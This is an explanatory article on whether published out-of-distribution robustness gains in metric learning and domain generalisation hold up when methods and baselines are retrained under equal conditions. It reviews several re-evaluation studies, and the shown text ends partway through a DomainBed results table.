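# Do reported gains in out-of-distribution robustness survive fair comparison?

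## Distribution shift, learned representations and what counts as a reproduced gain

Out-of-distribution robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to stay accurate on data unlike the data it learned from. Researchers call the difference between the two a distribution shift. Such shifts are common. For example, a tumour classifier trained on tissue slides from a few hospitals can lose accuracy at another hospital whose stains look slightly different. Many papers propose training methods to reduce that loss and report gains over earlier methods. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, cast serious doubt on these gains when they re-ran a range of methods under common conditions and found most of the advantage gone.

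### Representations, and the data that train and test them

A neural network that classifies images works in two stages. The first, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call the featurizer φ, turns an input x into a vector of numbers φ(x), often several hundred or a few thousand long. This vector is called the representation, or embedding, of the input. The second stage, a classifier w, maps the vector to a label, so the whole model is f(x) = w(φ(x)). Training determines what the numbers in the vector stand for, and several quite different kinds of vector may serve the training task equally well. A tissue slide from a new hospital should get a sensible vector if the embedding tracks the shape of the cells, but may not if it tracks the tint of the stain. Much of the work on robustness therefore tries to improve φ.

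To train φ, researchers usually start from a backbone, a network already trained on a large general collection such as the ImageNet photographs, and then adjust it on the smaller dataset they care about.

Researchers divide their data into three parts. They use training data to set the network's internal weights. Validation data, which play no part in setting the weights, are used to choose hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) and to pick one model from the many a project produces, a step called model selection. Test data are used at the end to estimate how well the chosen model will do on new cases. This estimate is sound only if the test data did not influence the weights, the hyperparameters or the choice of model.

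A test is in-distribution (ID) when the training, validation and test data all come from the same source, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when the test data come from a different source. In an OOD test, validation data from the training source may be a poor guide to accuracy on the target. Labelled data from the target would be a good guide, but nobody has them in real deployment. Using such labels to choose a model is called oracle selection.

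### The baseline and two families of methods

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given n training examples with inputs x and labels y, and a loss ℓ that grows as predictions get worse, ERM looks for the model with the smallest average loss:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

If training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, a low average loss on a large enough training set is good evidence of a low average loss on the test set. This argument no longer holds when the distribution shifts. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), which minimizes average training loss, may still do well under a shift, but nothing in its objective is designed for that. ERM is therefore the natural baseline, and a method meant to add robustness should beat it.

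In domain generalisation, the training data come from several domains, which are groups of data with a common origin, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons. The goal is to do well on a new domain, such as sketches, with no examples from it available beforehand. (If unlabelled sketches were available, this would be the easier problem of domain adaptation.) With no information about the target domain, a method has to assume that something stays constant across all domains, including the unseen one, and methods differ mainly in what they assume. CORAL, for example, penalises differences between the training domains in the mean and covariance of their embeddings. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for embeddings on which the same linear classifier works best in every training domain.

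Metric learning drops the fixed list of labels. It trains φ so that similar items get nearby embeddings and dissimilar items distant ones. The triplet loss, one of its classic tools, takes an anchor image, a positive example that resembles it and a negative example that does not:

$$L = \max(0,\; d_{ap} - d_{an} + m)$$

Here d_ap is the distance from anchor to positive, d_an is the distance from anchor to negative, and m is a margin. The loss is zero when the negative is at least m farther from the anchor than the positive is. To use the trained network, one embeds a query image and retrieves its nearest neighbours from a database. Face verification uses this approach because most of the people it must tell apart were not in the training set.

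### Five kinds of shift

The standard test in metric learning uses classes that were absent from training. The CUB200 dataset, for example, contains photographs of about 200 kinds of bird, and the usual split trains on half of the kinds and tests on the other half. A network does well if it maps two pictures of the same unseen kind to nearby points.

When a model is tested on a new domain, the labels stay the same but the data come from a different source. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, includes tissue slides from five hospitals. The model must detect tumours in slides from a hospital that supplied no training data.

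Subgroup proportions can differ between training and test even when every subgroup appears in training. In another WILDS dataset, models classify land use from satellite images. Koh and colleagues report a model with 55.3% accuracy on images from the Americas and 32.8% on images from Africa. Its accuracy would be about 44% on a test set split evenly between the two regions, and a test set with more American images would give the same model a higher score. Researchers who study this kind of shift therefore report worst-group accuracy, here 32.8%. Koh and colleagues describe both new domains and changed subgroup proportions by treating the data as a weighted mixture of domains. A new domain has zero weight in training, while a subgroup whose proportion changes has some weight in training and a different weight in the test.

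A spurious correlation is a relationship between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but disappears, or even reverses, in the target data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced a widely used toy example, Colored MNIST. The task is to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape agrees with the label only 75% of the time. Each image is also red or green, and the colour agrees with the label for 80% of images in one training set, 90% in another and 10% in the test set. An ERM network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% on the test set, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The same kind of network scored 73.0% on the test set when the images were greyscale.

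Corruption degrades an image without changing its class or scene. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital corruption to ImageNet validation images, each at five severities. A network is supposed to train only on clean images and then classify the corrupted ones.

These kinds of distribution shift can overlap. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by pasting birds onto backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appear over water. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The shift can be described as a spurious correlation between bird and background, or as a rare subgroup of waterbirds on land. A network trained with ERM averaged 97.3% accuracy on test data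 with the same mix as the training data, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. *Change is Hard* (2023) sorts subgroup shifts into four basic types and notes that real datasets often contain several at once.

Still, the distinctions matter for judging methods. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, treat each image as a bundle of attributes, one of which is the label. Suppose the label is shape and the other attribute is colour. The joint distribution factors as

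$$p(\text{shape}, \text{colour}) = p(\text{shape} \mid \text{colour})\; p(\text{colour})$$

Making red rare in training, or leaving it out, changes the second factor, while making most red objects squares changes the first. A claim that a method is more robust is incomplete unless it names the shift. A method that gives extra weight to rare groups can't do so for red objects when training contains none, and a method that suppresses colour has no obvious way to help against blur. Koh and colleagues point to earlier work in which a technique that improved robustness on a standard image dataset consistently harmed it on satellite images.

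### Three questions inside the word "reproducible"

The vocabulary of reproduction is a muddle. For the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, a result is reproducible if an independent group can obtain it with the authors' own code and data, and replicable if the group can obtain it with materials of its own making, according to ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*. Until 2020 ACM used the two words the other way round, and it swapped them, as ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains, to match other sciences. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, cite a review that went through 34 definitions of these and related terms without finding an agreed one. It is easier to set the words aside and ask separate questions:

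1. Does the authors' code give the authors' number?
2. Does an independent implementation, written from the published description, give it?
3. Does the advantage over a baseline remain when the method and the baseline get equal treatment?

Reimplementing a method independently is already a demanding test. Desai and colleagues report that Raff tried in 2019 to rebuild the results of 255 papers without using their authors' code, and succeeded for 63.5% of them. But re-running and rebuilding both check only the new method's accuracy. A gain also depends on the baseline's accuracy, which often comes from an older paper with an older network. Desai and colleagues say that reproduction, as they define it, checks whether researchers carried out an experiment correctly, not whether its design suited the claim. The dispute over robustness gains is almost entirely about whether the new method and the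 baseline were treated equally. The nearest established term for this question is inferential reproducibility, which *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as reaching similar conclusions from varied experimental set-ups.

### What has to be equal

Researchers can credit a gain to a method only if they hold constant everything else that could have produced it. In this field, that means at least six factors.

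- The backbone. A better pretrained network gives better embeddings before the new method has done anything.
- The embedding size. Longer vectors carry more information, and in metric learning they raise accuracy by themselves.
- The augmentation, meaning the random crops, flips and colour changes that researchers apply to training images. If an augmentation happens to imitate the shift (turning some photographs grey before a test on pencil sketches, say), it supplies robustness that the method may then get credit for.
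- The tuning budget, or how many hyperparameter settings each method gets. The best of fifty attempts will usually beat a single attempt, even for the same method.
- The selection rule. A method whose authors chose its settings by looking at target labels has had help that a baseline without oracle selection did not.
- The number of random seeds. A seed fixes the accidents of training, such as the initial weights. In an extreme case that Desai and colleagues cite, 16 runs of one small network with identical settings ended anywhere between 8.6% and 99.0% accuracy. One run per method settles little when the claimed gain is a point or two.

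A fair comparison does not always require treating methods identically. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain generalisation method is incomplete without its own selection rule, because any such rule rests on an assumption about how the target resembles the training data. On that argument, two methods may fairly use different rules, provided that neither has access to target labels. Similarly, an equal tuning budget can favour the simpler method, which is often ERM, because twenty trials cover the settings of a method with two hyperparameters far better than those of a method with six.

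A result can reproduce even when the gain does not, as an invented example shows. A paper proposes a method, M, for recognising objects in sketches after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons. It reports 84.0% accuracy on the sketches for M and 79.0% for ERM, the latter copied from an older publication. A second laboratory runs the released code and gets 84.0%, and a third reimplements M from the description and gets 83.9%. A fourth laboratory checks how the original figures were produced. It finds that ERM used a smaller backbone at default settings, while M's score was the best on the sketches among 60 settings. With M's larger backbone, ERM rises to 81.8%. With 60 settings of its own, it reaches 82.4%, averaged over ten seeds and with all choices made on held-out photographs, paintings and cartoons. Under the same selection rule and number of seeds, M falls to 82.6%. The original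 figures were accurate and M works about as well as reported, but its gain over ERM shrinks from five percentage points to 0.2, which is less than either method varies from one seed to the next.

Researchers disagree about how much of the published record looks like this. One view is that unequal comparison explains most reported gains. In the final version of their study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method they tested beat ERM by more than one point. A second view is that methods work when their design fits the shift at hand, and that averaging over unrelated benchmarks hides this. Sagawa and colleagues, for example, raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 points by training against the loss of the worst group. A third view is that robustness comes mainly from the breadth of the pretraining data and the scale of the network, and that the choice of method matters much less. Wiles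 and colleagues, who trained more than 85,000 models, give some support to the second and third views. They found real progress over ERM, with large gains from pretraining and augmentation in many cases, but no method that was consistently best. The three views differ on whether a comparison is fair if a method uses information that ERM ignores, such as group labels; whether to score a method on the shift it targets or on an average of many; and whether to hold the backbone fixed or study it as the main cause of robustness. They also differ on whether anyone can pick the better model without target labels, whether gains of a point or two exceed the noise, whether benchmarks contain the shifts they are meant to test, and whether large pretrained models that do well on "unseen" data had similar examples in their pretraining sets, which is known as contamination.

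## The case that gains vanish under equal conditions: metric learning

The view that most reported gains come from unequal comparisons is best supported in metric learning. Researchers in this field have tested on the same three photo collections for years, and between 2019 and 2024 four groups retrained competing methods under common conditions.

CUB200 contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, Cars196 has 16,185 photographs of 196 kinds of car, and Stanford Online Products (SOP) has 120,053 photographs of 22,634 products. Researchers train on some classes in each collection and test on the others, so a classifier trained on the first hundred bird species has no label for the other hundred. It can only supply embeddings, and those of two photographs of an unseen species will be close together only if the features that separate the training species also separate the new ones.

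### Two classic losses and two scores

The contrastive loss, which dates from 2006, works on pairs of images. Let d_p be the distance between two images of the same class and d_n the distance between two images of different classes:

$$L = \max(0,\; d_p - m_{pos}) + \max(0,\; m_{neg} - d_n)$$

The loss is zero once matching images lie within m_pos of each other and non-matching images lie at least m_neg apart. Many programmers set m_pos to zero, so that training never stops pulling matching images together. The same two thresholds apply to every class, even though some species vary far more in appearance than others. In theory, the triplet loss avoids this problem because it depends only on the difference between two distances.

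Suppose two photographs of a gull are 0.6 apart, and a photograph of a tern is 0.8 from the first. With m_pos = 0 and m_neg = 0.5, the contrastive loss is 0.6, all from the gull pair. The triplet loss with a margin of 0.1 is zero, because the tern is 0.2 farther from the first gull photograph than the second is, which exceeds the margin.

Most later losses change how these formulas weight the pairs. Another family of losses replaces the second image with a learned vector for each training class, often called a proxy. These losses train the network much like an ordinary classifier. They include ArcFace and CosFace, originally designed for face recognition.

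The usual score is Recall@1, the share of test images whose nearest neighbour has the same class. (With a single neighbour, recall and precision coincide in this field's usage, so some authors write Precision@1.) It ignores everything beyond the nearest neighbour. Musgrave and colleagues therefore preferred mean average precision at R, or MAP@R, where R is the number of other images in the query's class:

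$$\text{MAP@R} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} P(i)$$

Here P(i) is the share of correct images among the first i results if result i is itself correct, and zero if it is not. For a query with R = 10, the two scores can differ widely:

| Correct images among the 10 nearest | Recall@1 (%) | MAP@R (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 1st | 100 | 10 |
| The 1st and the 10th | 100 | 12 |
| The 1st and the 2nd | 100 | 20 |
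| All ten | 100 | 100 |

When the 1st and 10th results are correct, P(1) is 1 and P(10) is 2/10, so MAP@R is (1 + 0.2)/10, or 12%. Recall@1 is 100% in every row.

Normalised mutual information, a third common score, measures how well clusters of embeddings match the true classes, but it can be very misleading. A GoogleNet with random weights scored 81.2 on SOP and 23.6 on CUB200, because the score tends to rise with the number of classes.

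### How the published comparisons were unequal

Musgrave and colleagues measured how much the backbone alone contributes by testing three ImageNet-pretrained networks on CUB200 with no further training. Recall@1 was 41.1% for GoogleNet, 48.7% for ResNet50 and 51.1% for BN-Inception. A widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50 and claimed huge gains over methods that had used GoogleNet, so it started about 7.6 points ahead on CUB200.

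Other advantages were harder to spot. Most papers described a simple way of cropping training images, but the released code for some recent ones used a more elaborate method that helps reduce overfitting. In the code for a 2019 paper, the programmers froze the network's batch-normalisation parameters, which the paper did not mention, and noted in a comment that this added about two points on CUB200.

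The old baselines had the opposite problem. Many of the low scores for the contrastive and triplet losses seem to go back to the 2016 paper that introduced the lifted structure method. Its implementation drew only N/2 pairs or N/3 triplets from a batch of N images, so a batch of 32 used 16 of its 496 possible pairs. The implementation also set the triplet margin to 1, although the best value tends to be near 0.1. With a margin of 1, the gulls and the tern above would give a loss of 0.8 instead of zero. Musgrave and colleagues scale every embedding to length 1, so two embeddings can be at most 2 apart, and a margin of 1 is half the available range. Later authors mostly copied the low scores, which let many of them report relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss and nearly 50% over the triplet loss.

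Most authors also had no validation set. They checked accuracy on the test classes at intervals during training, reported the highest value, and tuned hyperparameters on the same classes. *Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning* (DeMoor and Prevost, 2024) gives a rough idea of how much this inflates scores, because it reports results for a new loss tuned with and without a validation set. With one, the loss reached a Recall@1 of 71.8% on CUB200, 90.7% on Cars196 and 81.6% on SOP. Without one, it reached 72.6%, 91.2% and 81.9%. A difference of 0.3 to 0.8 points can't explain a doubling of accuracy, but it is similar in size to the gaps between recent methods. In the comparison without validation sets, the new loss led the next best on CUB200 by 0.7 points. DeMoor and Prevost add that most authors in the field still tune on the test set.

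### The 2020 re-run

To remove these differences, Musgrave and colleagues trained models with 13 different losses in a single set-up. They also tested one of these losses combined with a rule for picking informative pairs. Every method used a pretrained BN-Inception network, an embedding of 128 numbers, batches of 32 images, the same cropping and the same optimiser.

The researchers used only the first half of the classes for tuning and divided it into four blocks. They trained four networks, each on three blocks, and validated each network on the block it hadn't seen. The validation classes, like the test classes, were therefore absent from training. For each loss, they ran 50 rounds of Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next hyperparameters. At four networks per round, they trained 200 networks for each loss on each dataset. They then repeated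 training ten times with the best settings and tested on the second half of the classes. They scored the four networks in two ways, by averaging their separate accuracies and by joining their embeddings into one vector of 512 numbers.

The table gives Precision@1 for the joined embeddings of selected methods, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | CUB200 (%) | Cars196 (%) | SOP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
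| Pretrained network only | 51.05 | 46.89 | 50.71 |
| Contrastive (2006) | 68.13 ± 0.31 | 81.78 ± 0.43 | 73.12 ± 0.20 |
| Triplet (2006) | 64.24 ± 0.26 | 79.13 ± 0.42 | 72.65 ± 0.28 |
| Normalised softmax (2017) | 65.65 ± 0.30 | 83.16 ± 0.25 | 75.67 ± 0.17 |
| CosFace (2018) | 67.32 ± 0.32 | 85.52 ± 0.24 | 75.79 ± 0.14 |
| ArcFace (2019) | 67.50 ± 0.25 | 85.44 ± 0.28 | 76.20 ± 0.27 |
| FastAP (2019) | 63.17 ± 0.34 | 78.45 ± 0.52 | 72.59 ± 0.26 |

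Musgrave and colleagues concluded that real improvement over the years had been "marginal at best", and the CUB200 results support this. The contrastive loss had the highest Precision@1 of all 14 entries, and its MAP@R of 26.53 was close to the best, CosFace's 26.70. FastAP did worse than both classic losses, contrastive and triplet, though it was published thirteen years later.

On the other two datasets the phrase is too strong. The contrastive loss trailed the best method by 3.7 points on Cars196 and 3.1 points on SOP, several times the width of the confidence intervals. Switching from the contrastive loss to CosFace on Cars196 removes about a fifth of the errors. The triplet loss trailed by more, including 6.4 points on Cars196. The contrastive loss also trailed in MAP@R, scoring 24.89 against a best of 28.07 on Cars196 and 44.39 against 47.41 on SOP. The intervals cover only the variation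 between runs at one chosen setting, not any luck in the 50-round search, but such luck is unlikely to explain gaps of this size on two datasets.

Still, the best method improved Precision@1 over the contrastive loss by only 4.6% on Cars196 and 4.2% on SOP, while many authors had claimed improvements of more than 100%. The contrastive loss achieved about 90% of the best method's improvement over the pretrained network on Cars196 and 88% on SOP.

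The remaining advantage does not follow the year of publication either. On SOP, all five losses with learned class vectors beat all nine entries that compare images with images, and two of those five date from 2017. Part of this gap likely reflects small batches rather than a better formula. For losses that compare images with one another, each batch held four images from each of only eight classes, out of the thousands in SOP's training half. A loss with class vectors compares every image in the batch with all the training classes at each step.

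### Two other comparisons

A year earlier, Fehérvári, Ravichandran and Appalaraju (2019) had run a similar comparison in *Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms*. They reimplemented 12 methods, used a batch size of 120 for all of them and tuned each one by grid search. Eleven of the 12 had published Recall@1 figures on Cars196, ranging from 49.2% to 84.2%. Under common conditions, the same 11 ranged from 60.9% to 77.0%, less than half the original spread.

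The four methods with the lowest published scores each gained more than nine points. One of them, structured clustering, went from 58.1% to 73.3% with the same embedding size and type of backbone as in its original paper, so the gain must have come from implementation and tuning. The six methods with the highest published scores all fell. Ranked list loss, for example, dropped from 74.0% to 69.8% when the researchers cut its embedding from 512 numbers to 64 and removed some extra steps. They suspected that these steps had produced much of the published result.

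The methods' scores still differed by as much as 16 points, however, and Fehérvári and colleagues did not claim that all methods perform equally. They found that a normalised classification loss with proxies was clearly the best in retrieval. They also judged the triplet loss with semi-hard sampling, a standard rule for choosing triplets, too weak to be worth comparing against any more. (They wrote that every other method beat it on all datasets, but in their own table for Cars196, prototype loss scored lower, at 59.5% against 60.9%.) Two features of the design weaken these rankings. The winning method used an embedding of 2,048 binary numbers, which takes the same storage as the 64 ordinary numbers that most rivals got but is not obviously equal in what it can represent. The researchers also describe no validation set, so the grid search may well have used the test classes. They did not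 test the contrastive loss, the baseline that did so well in 2020.

Roth, Milbich and colleagues (2020) compared 14 training objectives in *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning*, done at the same time as Musgrave and colleagues' study. They used a ResNet50 with 128-dimensional embeddings and averaged five runs. They tuned each loss with a small grid search around its original settings and described the search as cross-validated. Musgrave and colleagues objected that the search was narrow and that the study did not deal with feedback from the test set.

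The two studies nevertheless agree that the methods are much closer together than the literature implied. Roth and colleagues also found the same unevenness across datasets. The contrastive loss trailed margin loss, one of the two best methods on average, by 1.6 points of Recall@1 on CUB200, 4.1 on Cars196 and 5.2 on SOP. Both studies therefore show an old baseline nearly tying on birds and clearly losing on cars and products, so the pattern is not an accident of one laboratory's set-up.

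The two studies disagree about which methods perform best. Musgrave and colleagues measured a Precision@1 of 71.0% for margin loss on SOP, the lowest of their 14 entries. Roth and colleagues measured 78.4% on the same dataset, ahead of ArcFace at 77.7%. The studies used different backbones and optimisers, but the difference in sampling probably matters more. Margin loss came out in 2017 with distance-weighted sampling, which chooses negative examples across the whole range of distances. Most random negatives are so far from the anchor that the network learns almost nothing from them. Musgrave and colleagues tested margin loss without distance-weighted sampling, while Roth and colleagues used it with margin loss and several other losses.

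Roth and colleagues measured the effect of sampling by training the classic triplet loss with different rules for choosing triplets. Random triplets gave a Recall@1 of 58.5% on CUB200, 70.6% on Cars196 and 67.9% on SOP, while distance-weighted triplets gave 62.9%, 79.1% and 77.4%. The loss formula, network and optimiser were the same in both cases, so the gain of 4 to 10 points is real and came from the choice of training triplets. A study that compares only loss formulas would miss this gain.

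Even when every method uses the same backbone, the ranking can depend on which backbone is chosen. On CUB200, Fehérvári and colleagues found that margin loss ranked ninth of 12 on Inception-BN, with a Recall@1 of 51.3%. On ResNet50 it rose to second, with 59.6%, while three of the ten methods they ran on both networks got worse. Roth and colleagues report a similar effect for embedding size, where the losses perform differently at 128 dimensions but seem to converge at 512. These comparisons treat all methods the same, but each shared set-up suits some methods better than others, so a lead of a few points in one is weak evidence of a lead in another.

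### A regulariser and its explanation

Roth and colleagues also proposed a method of their own, which makes a useful test case because they measured it under the equal conditions they recommend. They began by asking what distinguishes embeddings that work well on unseen classes. For each trained network they computed the singular values of the training embeddings, which measure how far the embeddings spread along each independent direction. They dropped the largest value, scaled the rest to sum to one, and compared this spectrum S with a uniform one, U:

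$$\rho = \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, S)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. A low ρ means that the embeddings vary in many directions, and a high ρ means that training has concentrated the variation in a few. Across losses, Recall@1 on the test classes fell as ρ rose, with correlations of at least 0.63 in magnitude. The proposed explanation is that a network under strong pressure to separate the training classes discards features it doesn't need for that task, such as beak shape if it doesn't distinguish any of the training birds. The test classes may differ in those discarded features.

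Their regulariser counters this compression by swapping the negative example in a triplet or pair for a positive one with some fixed probability. Training then sometimes pushes two images of the same class apart, so the network has to keep some features that vary within a class.

The effect was clear on Cars196. Scores rose from 77.7% to 82.4% in one configuration of margin loss and from 79.9% to 81.1% in another, from 79.1% to 81.2% with triplet loss, and from 75.8% to 81.1% with contrastive loss. On CUB200 the gains ranged from 0.1 points for one loss to 2.1 for contrastive loss. Scores barely changed on SOP, where triplet loss went from 77.39% to 77.33%. Roth and colleagues reported boosted performance on all the benchmarks, but their SOP figures hardly support that.

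### Splits with a larger shift

The later test of this regulariser came from a study with a broader aim. Milbich, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Generalization under Out-Of-Distribution Shifts in Deep Metric Learning*, asked how far the standard test is out of distribution at all. They measured the gap between training and test images with the Fréchet distance, calculated from the embeddings of an ImageNet-trained ResNet50. If the two sets of embeddings have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂, the distance is

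$$d = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The distance is zero when the means and covariances agree. It was 52.6 for the standard split of CUB200, compared with 4.9 for a random split with the same classes in the training and test sets. It was 8.6 for the standard split of Cars196, compared with 2.3 for a random split, and 3.4 for the standard split of SOP. The test classes are new in all three datasets, but the test images in Cars196 and SOP are statistically similar to the training images. A gain on those two standard splits is therefore weak evidence of robustness to any larger shift.

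To create larger shifts, Milbich and colleagues moved whole classes between the training and test halves. At each step they took training classes whose average embedding was far from the training mean and close to the test mean, and swapped them for test classes with the opposite property. They swapped two classes at a time on CUB200 and Cars196, and a thousand on SOP. When swapping no longer increased the distance between the halves, they deleted the classes closest to the other half, keeping at least half of the data. The hardest splits had distances of 173.9 on CUB200, 123.0 on Cars196 and 235.1 on SOP. They had measured these distances with a ResNet50, so they repeated the procedure with other pretrained networks and got a similar progression of difficulty.

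They then trained eight methods on every split, with five seeds each. Accuracy fell steadily for all of them as the distance grew. The ranking of the methods mostly held on CUB200 and Cars196, and the gaps between them widened on the harder splits. On SOP the ranking changed, with ArcFace and ProxyAnchor, both proxy-based losses, falling behind as the shift grew. ArcFace had been the most accurate loss on SOP in the study by Musgrave and colleagues, but here its Recall@1 averaged over all the shifts was 73.9%, the lowest of the eight. A user who chose a loss for product search from the standard benchmark could easily have ended up with one that does poorly under shift.

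S2SD and DiVA had the best averages. S2SD trains a network partly on targets the network itself produces, and DiVA adds self-supervised training tasks. S2SD averaged 67.7% on CUB200 and 80.2% on Cars196, against 63.6% and 74.5% for plain margin loss, but it led by only half a point on SOP. These results are evidence against the idea that all methods perform alike under equal conditions. However, several of the researchers who ran the comparison had also created S2SD and DiVA, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

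The same caution applies to the regulariser. Margin loss averaged 65.4% on CUB200, 77.3% on Cars196 and 74.9% on SOP with the regulariser, compared with 63.6%, 74.5% and 74.6% without it. The gain therefore appeared again over a wide range of shifts, though it was again close to zero on SOP. However, four people worked on both papers, so this is a repeat by largely the same team. Milbich and colleagues also tested the proposed explanation for the gain, which relies on ρ. They found no consistent relationship between accuracy and ρ across the new splits, or between accuracy and the other embedding properties they measured, so the regulariser may work for a reason nobody has identified.

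They also trained networks on one dataset and tested them on another, for instance training on birds and testing on cars. The distances were now between 349 and 386. Metric learning gave better results than the plain ImageNet network it started from in only a few cases. Most of the benefit from the losses seems to be limited to the kind of images the networks were trained on.

### Objections to the 2020 protocol

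The most concrete complaint against Musgrave and colleagues concerns batch size, and their own evidence supports it. When they repeated the CUB200 experiment with batches of 256 instead of 32, most results barely changed, but FastAP improved greatly and matched the other methods. FastAP estimates the quality of a ranking from the images in the batch. With four images per class, each query has only three correct answers to rank, so the estimate rests on very little data. The protocol therefore largely explains FastAP's poor results in the main tables. Roth and colleagues also found that larger batches generally helped, most of all on SOP, the dataset on which losses that compare images with one another did worst in 2020. Musgrave and colleagues give large-batch results only for CUB200.

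The learning rate raises a similar concern. The study fixed it at one millionth for the network's weights and let the search adjust it only for any additional weights that belonged to a loss. A loss that trains best at a different rate would have been at a disadvantage. The optimiser, RMSprop, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so differences in the scale of the losses should matter less. This makes a large distortion less likely, but only a search over the network's learning rate could rule it out.

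DeMoor and Prevost raised a different objection when they ran their own loss through a modified version of the protocol. Each network trains on three of the four blocks, so no single network learns from all the training classes. Joining four small embeddings is also not the same as training one large one. They therefore added a third scoring method, in which they kept the chosen hyperparameters, trained one network with a 512-dimensional embedding on the whole training half, and tested that network.

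This matters for the best-known result of 2020, the near-tie on the bird dataset CUB200. DeMoor and Prevost used ResNet50 for this dataset and trained in two phases, lowering the learning rate for the second. When they joined the embeddings of four small networks, the older contrastive loss had a MAP@R of 25.90 and the newer CosFace 26.95, a gap of about one point where Musgrave and colleagues had found 0.2. With a single full-size network, which is closer to what a practitioner would train, the gap grew to about three points, because the contrastive loss fell to 23.63 while CosFace barely changed, at 26.89. DeMoor and Prevost had invented neither loss, so they had no obvious reason to favour one of them.

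The results for their own loss show how much the scoring method can matter. The loss is a variant of the classification losses that draws each embedding towards a point beyond its class vector, on the side away from the other classes. With joined embeddings on CUB200, it reached a MAP@R of 28.47, which was 1.5 points above the next best loss in their table and well outside the confidence intervals. When the four embeddings were scored separately, the lead was about 0.2 points, inside the intervals. With a single full-size network, it came second to CosFace, 26.76 against 26.89. On Cars196, two older losses beat it with joined embeddings, but it came first with the full-size network. They reran only a few competitors and said that a full re-evaluation of recent losses would need a separate paper.

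All five studies trained their losses on backbones designed by 2016 and pretrained on ImageNet. Milbich and colleagues also tested some stronger pretrained networks, but without any metric learning on top. BiT, a large network pretrained on up to 14 million images, beat every metric-learning method on CUB200 but fell well short on Cars196. CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, came close on Cars196 when the shift was large. No generic network came near the trained methods on SOP. None of the five studies trained the competing losses on these stronger networks, so their results apply to metric learning with ImageNet backbones. The gaps between losses could be smaller or larger when training starts from a much better embedding.

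## The case that gains vanish under equal conditions: classifiers on unseen domains

Domain generalisation has much the same history of unequal comparison as metric learning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reviewed about a hundred articles from a decade of this research. The articles differed in their datasets, backbones and selection rules, and some did not explain how hyperparameters were chosen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore built DomainBed, a software testbed that runs every method through the same procedure.

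### One procedure for 14 algorithms

The ICLR 2021 version of the study covers 14 algorithms, including ERM, and seven image datasets. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST are synthetic, and the domains of Rotated MNIST are handwritten digits rotated by six different angles. The other five contain real images. PACS has photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same classes, OfficeHome has household objects in four styles, and DomainNet has about 586,000 images in six styles. VLCS combines four older photo collections. TerraIncognita has pictures of wild animals, with a separate domain for each camera location.

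Except on the two MNIST datasets, every method starts from the same ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, and uses the same augmentation. For one method on PACS, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Hide one domain, say sketches, and train on the other three, keeping back 20% of each for validation.
2. Draw 20 random combinations of hyperparameters and train a network with each.
3. Pick one of the 20 networks by a fixed selection rule and measure its accuracy on the sketches.
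4. Hide each of the other domains in turn and average the four accuracies.
5. Repeat everything three times with new hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 58,000 networks in total. Researchers in this field often repeat only the final training run, with settings already chosen, so their error bars omit the variation from the search for those settings. Step 5 includes that variation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also fixed a data leak in Rotated MNIST. Earlier researchers had used the same 1,000 digits in every domain, so the test digits had already appeared in training at other angles.

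### The one-point result

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz first compared ERM with the best published result on each of four datasets. ERM had the higher average, 81.9% against 81.6%. It won on three datasets and lost on PACS, where it scored 85.5% against the 87.8% reported in the 2020 paper that introduced a method called RSC. Part of ERM's overall success came from using a ResNet-50, since some of the older papers had used the smaller ResNet-18. The published RSC result also came from a ResNet-50, but when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran RSC themselves, it scored only 85.2% on PACS. They add that their results do not refute the earlier work, since a better implementation of a competing method might still beat ERM.

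The main comparison gives each method's average accuracy over all seven datasets. The three columns differ in the data used to choose among the 20 networks: held-out images from the training domains, a whole held-out training domain, or labelled images from the target domain (oracle selection).

| Method | Held-out images (%) | Left-out domain (%) | Oracle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
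| SagNet | 67.2 | 63.6 | 68.7 |
| Mixup | 66.7 | 63.8 | 69.0 |
| MLDG | 66.7 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| **ERM** | **66.6** | **63.2** | **68.7** |
| MTL | 66.2 | 63.5 | 68.5 |
| DANN | 66.1 | 63.4 | 67.7 |
| ARM | 66.1 | 62.2 | 68.1 |
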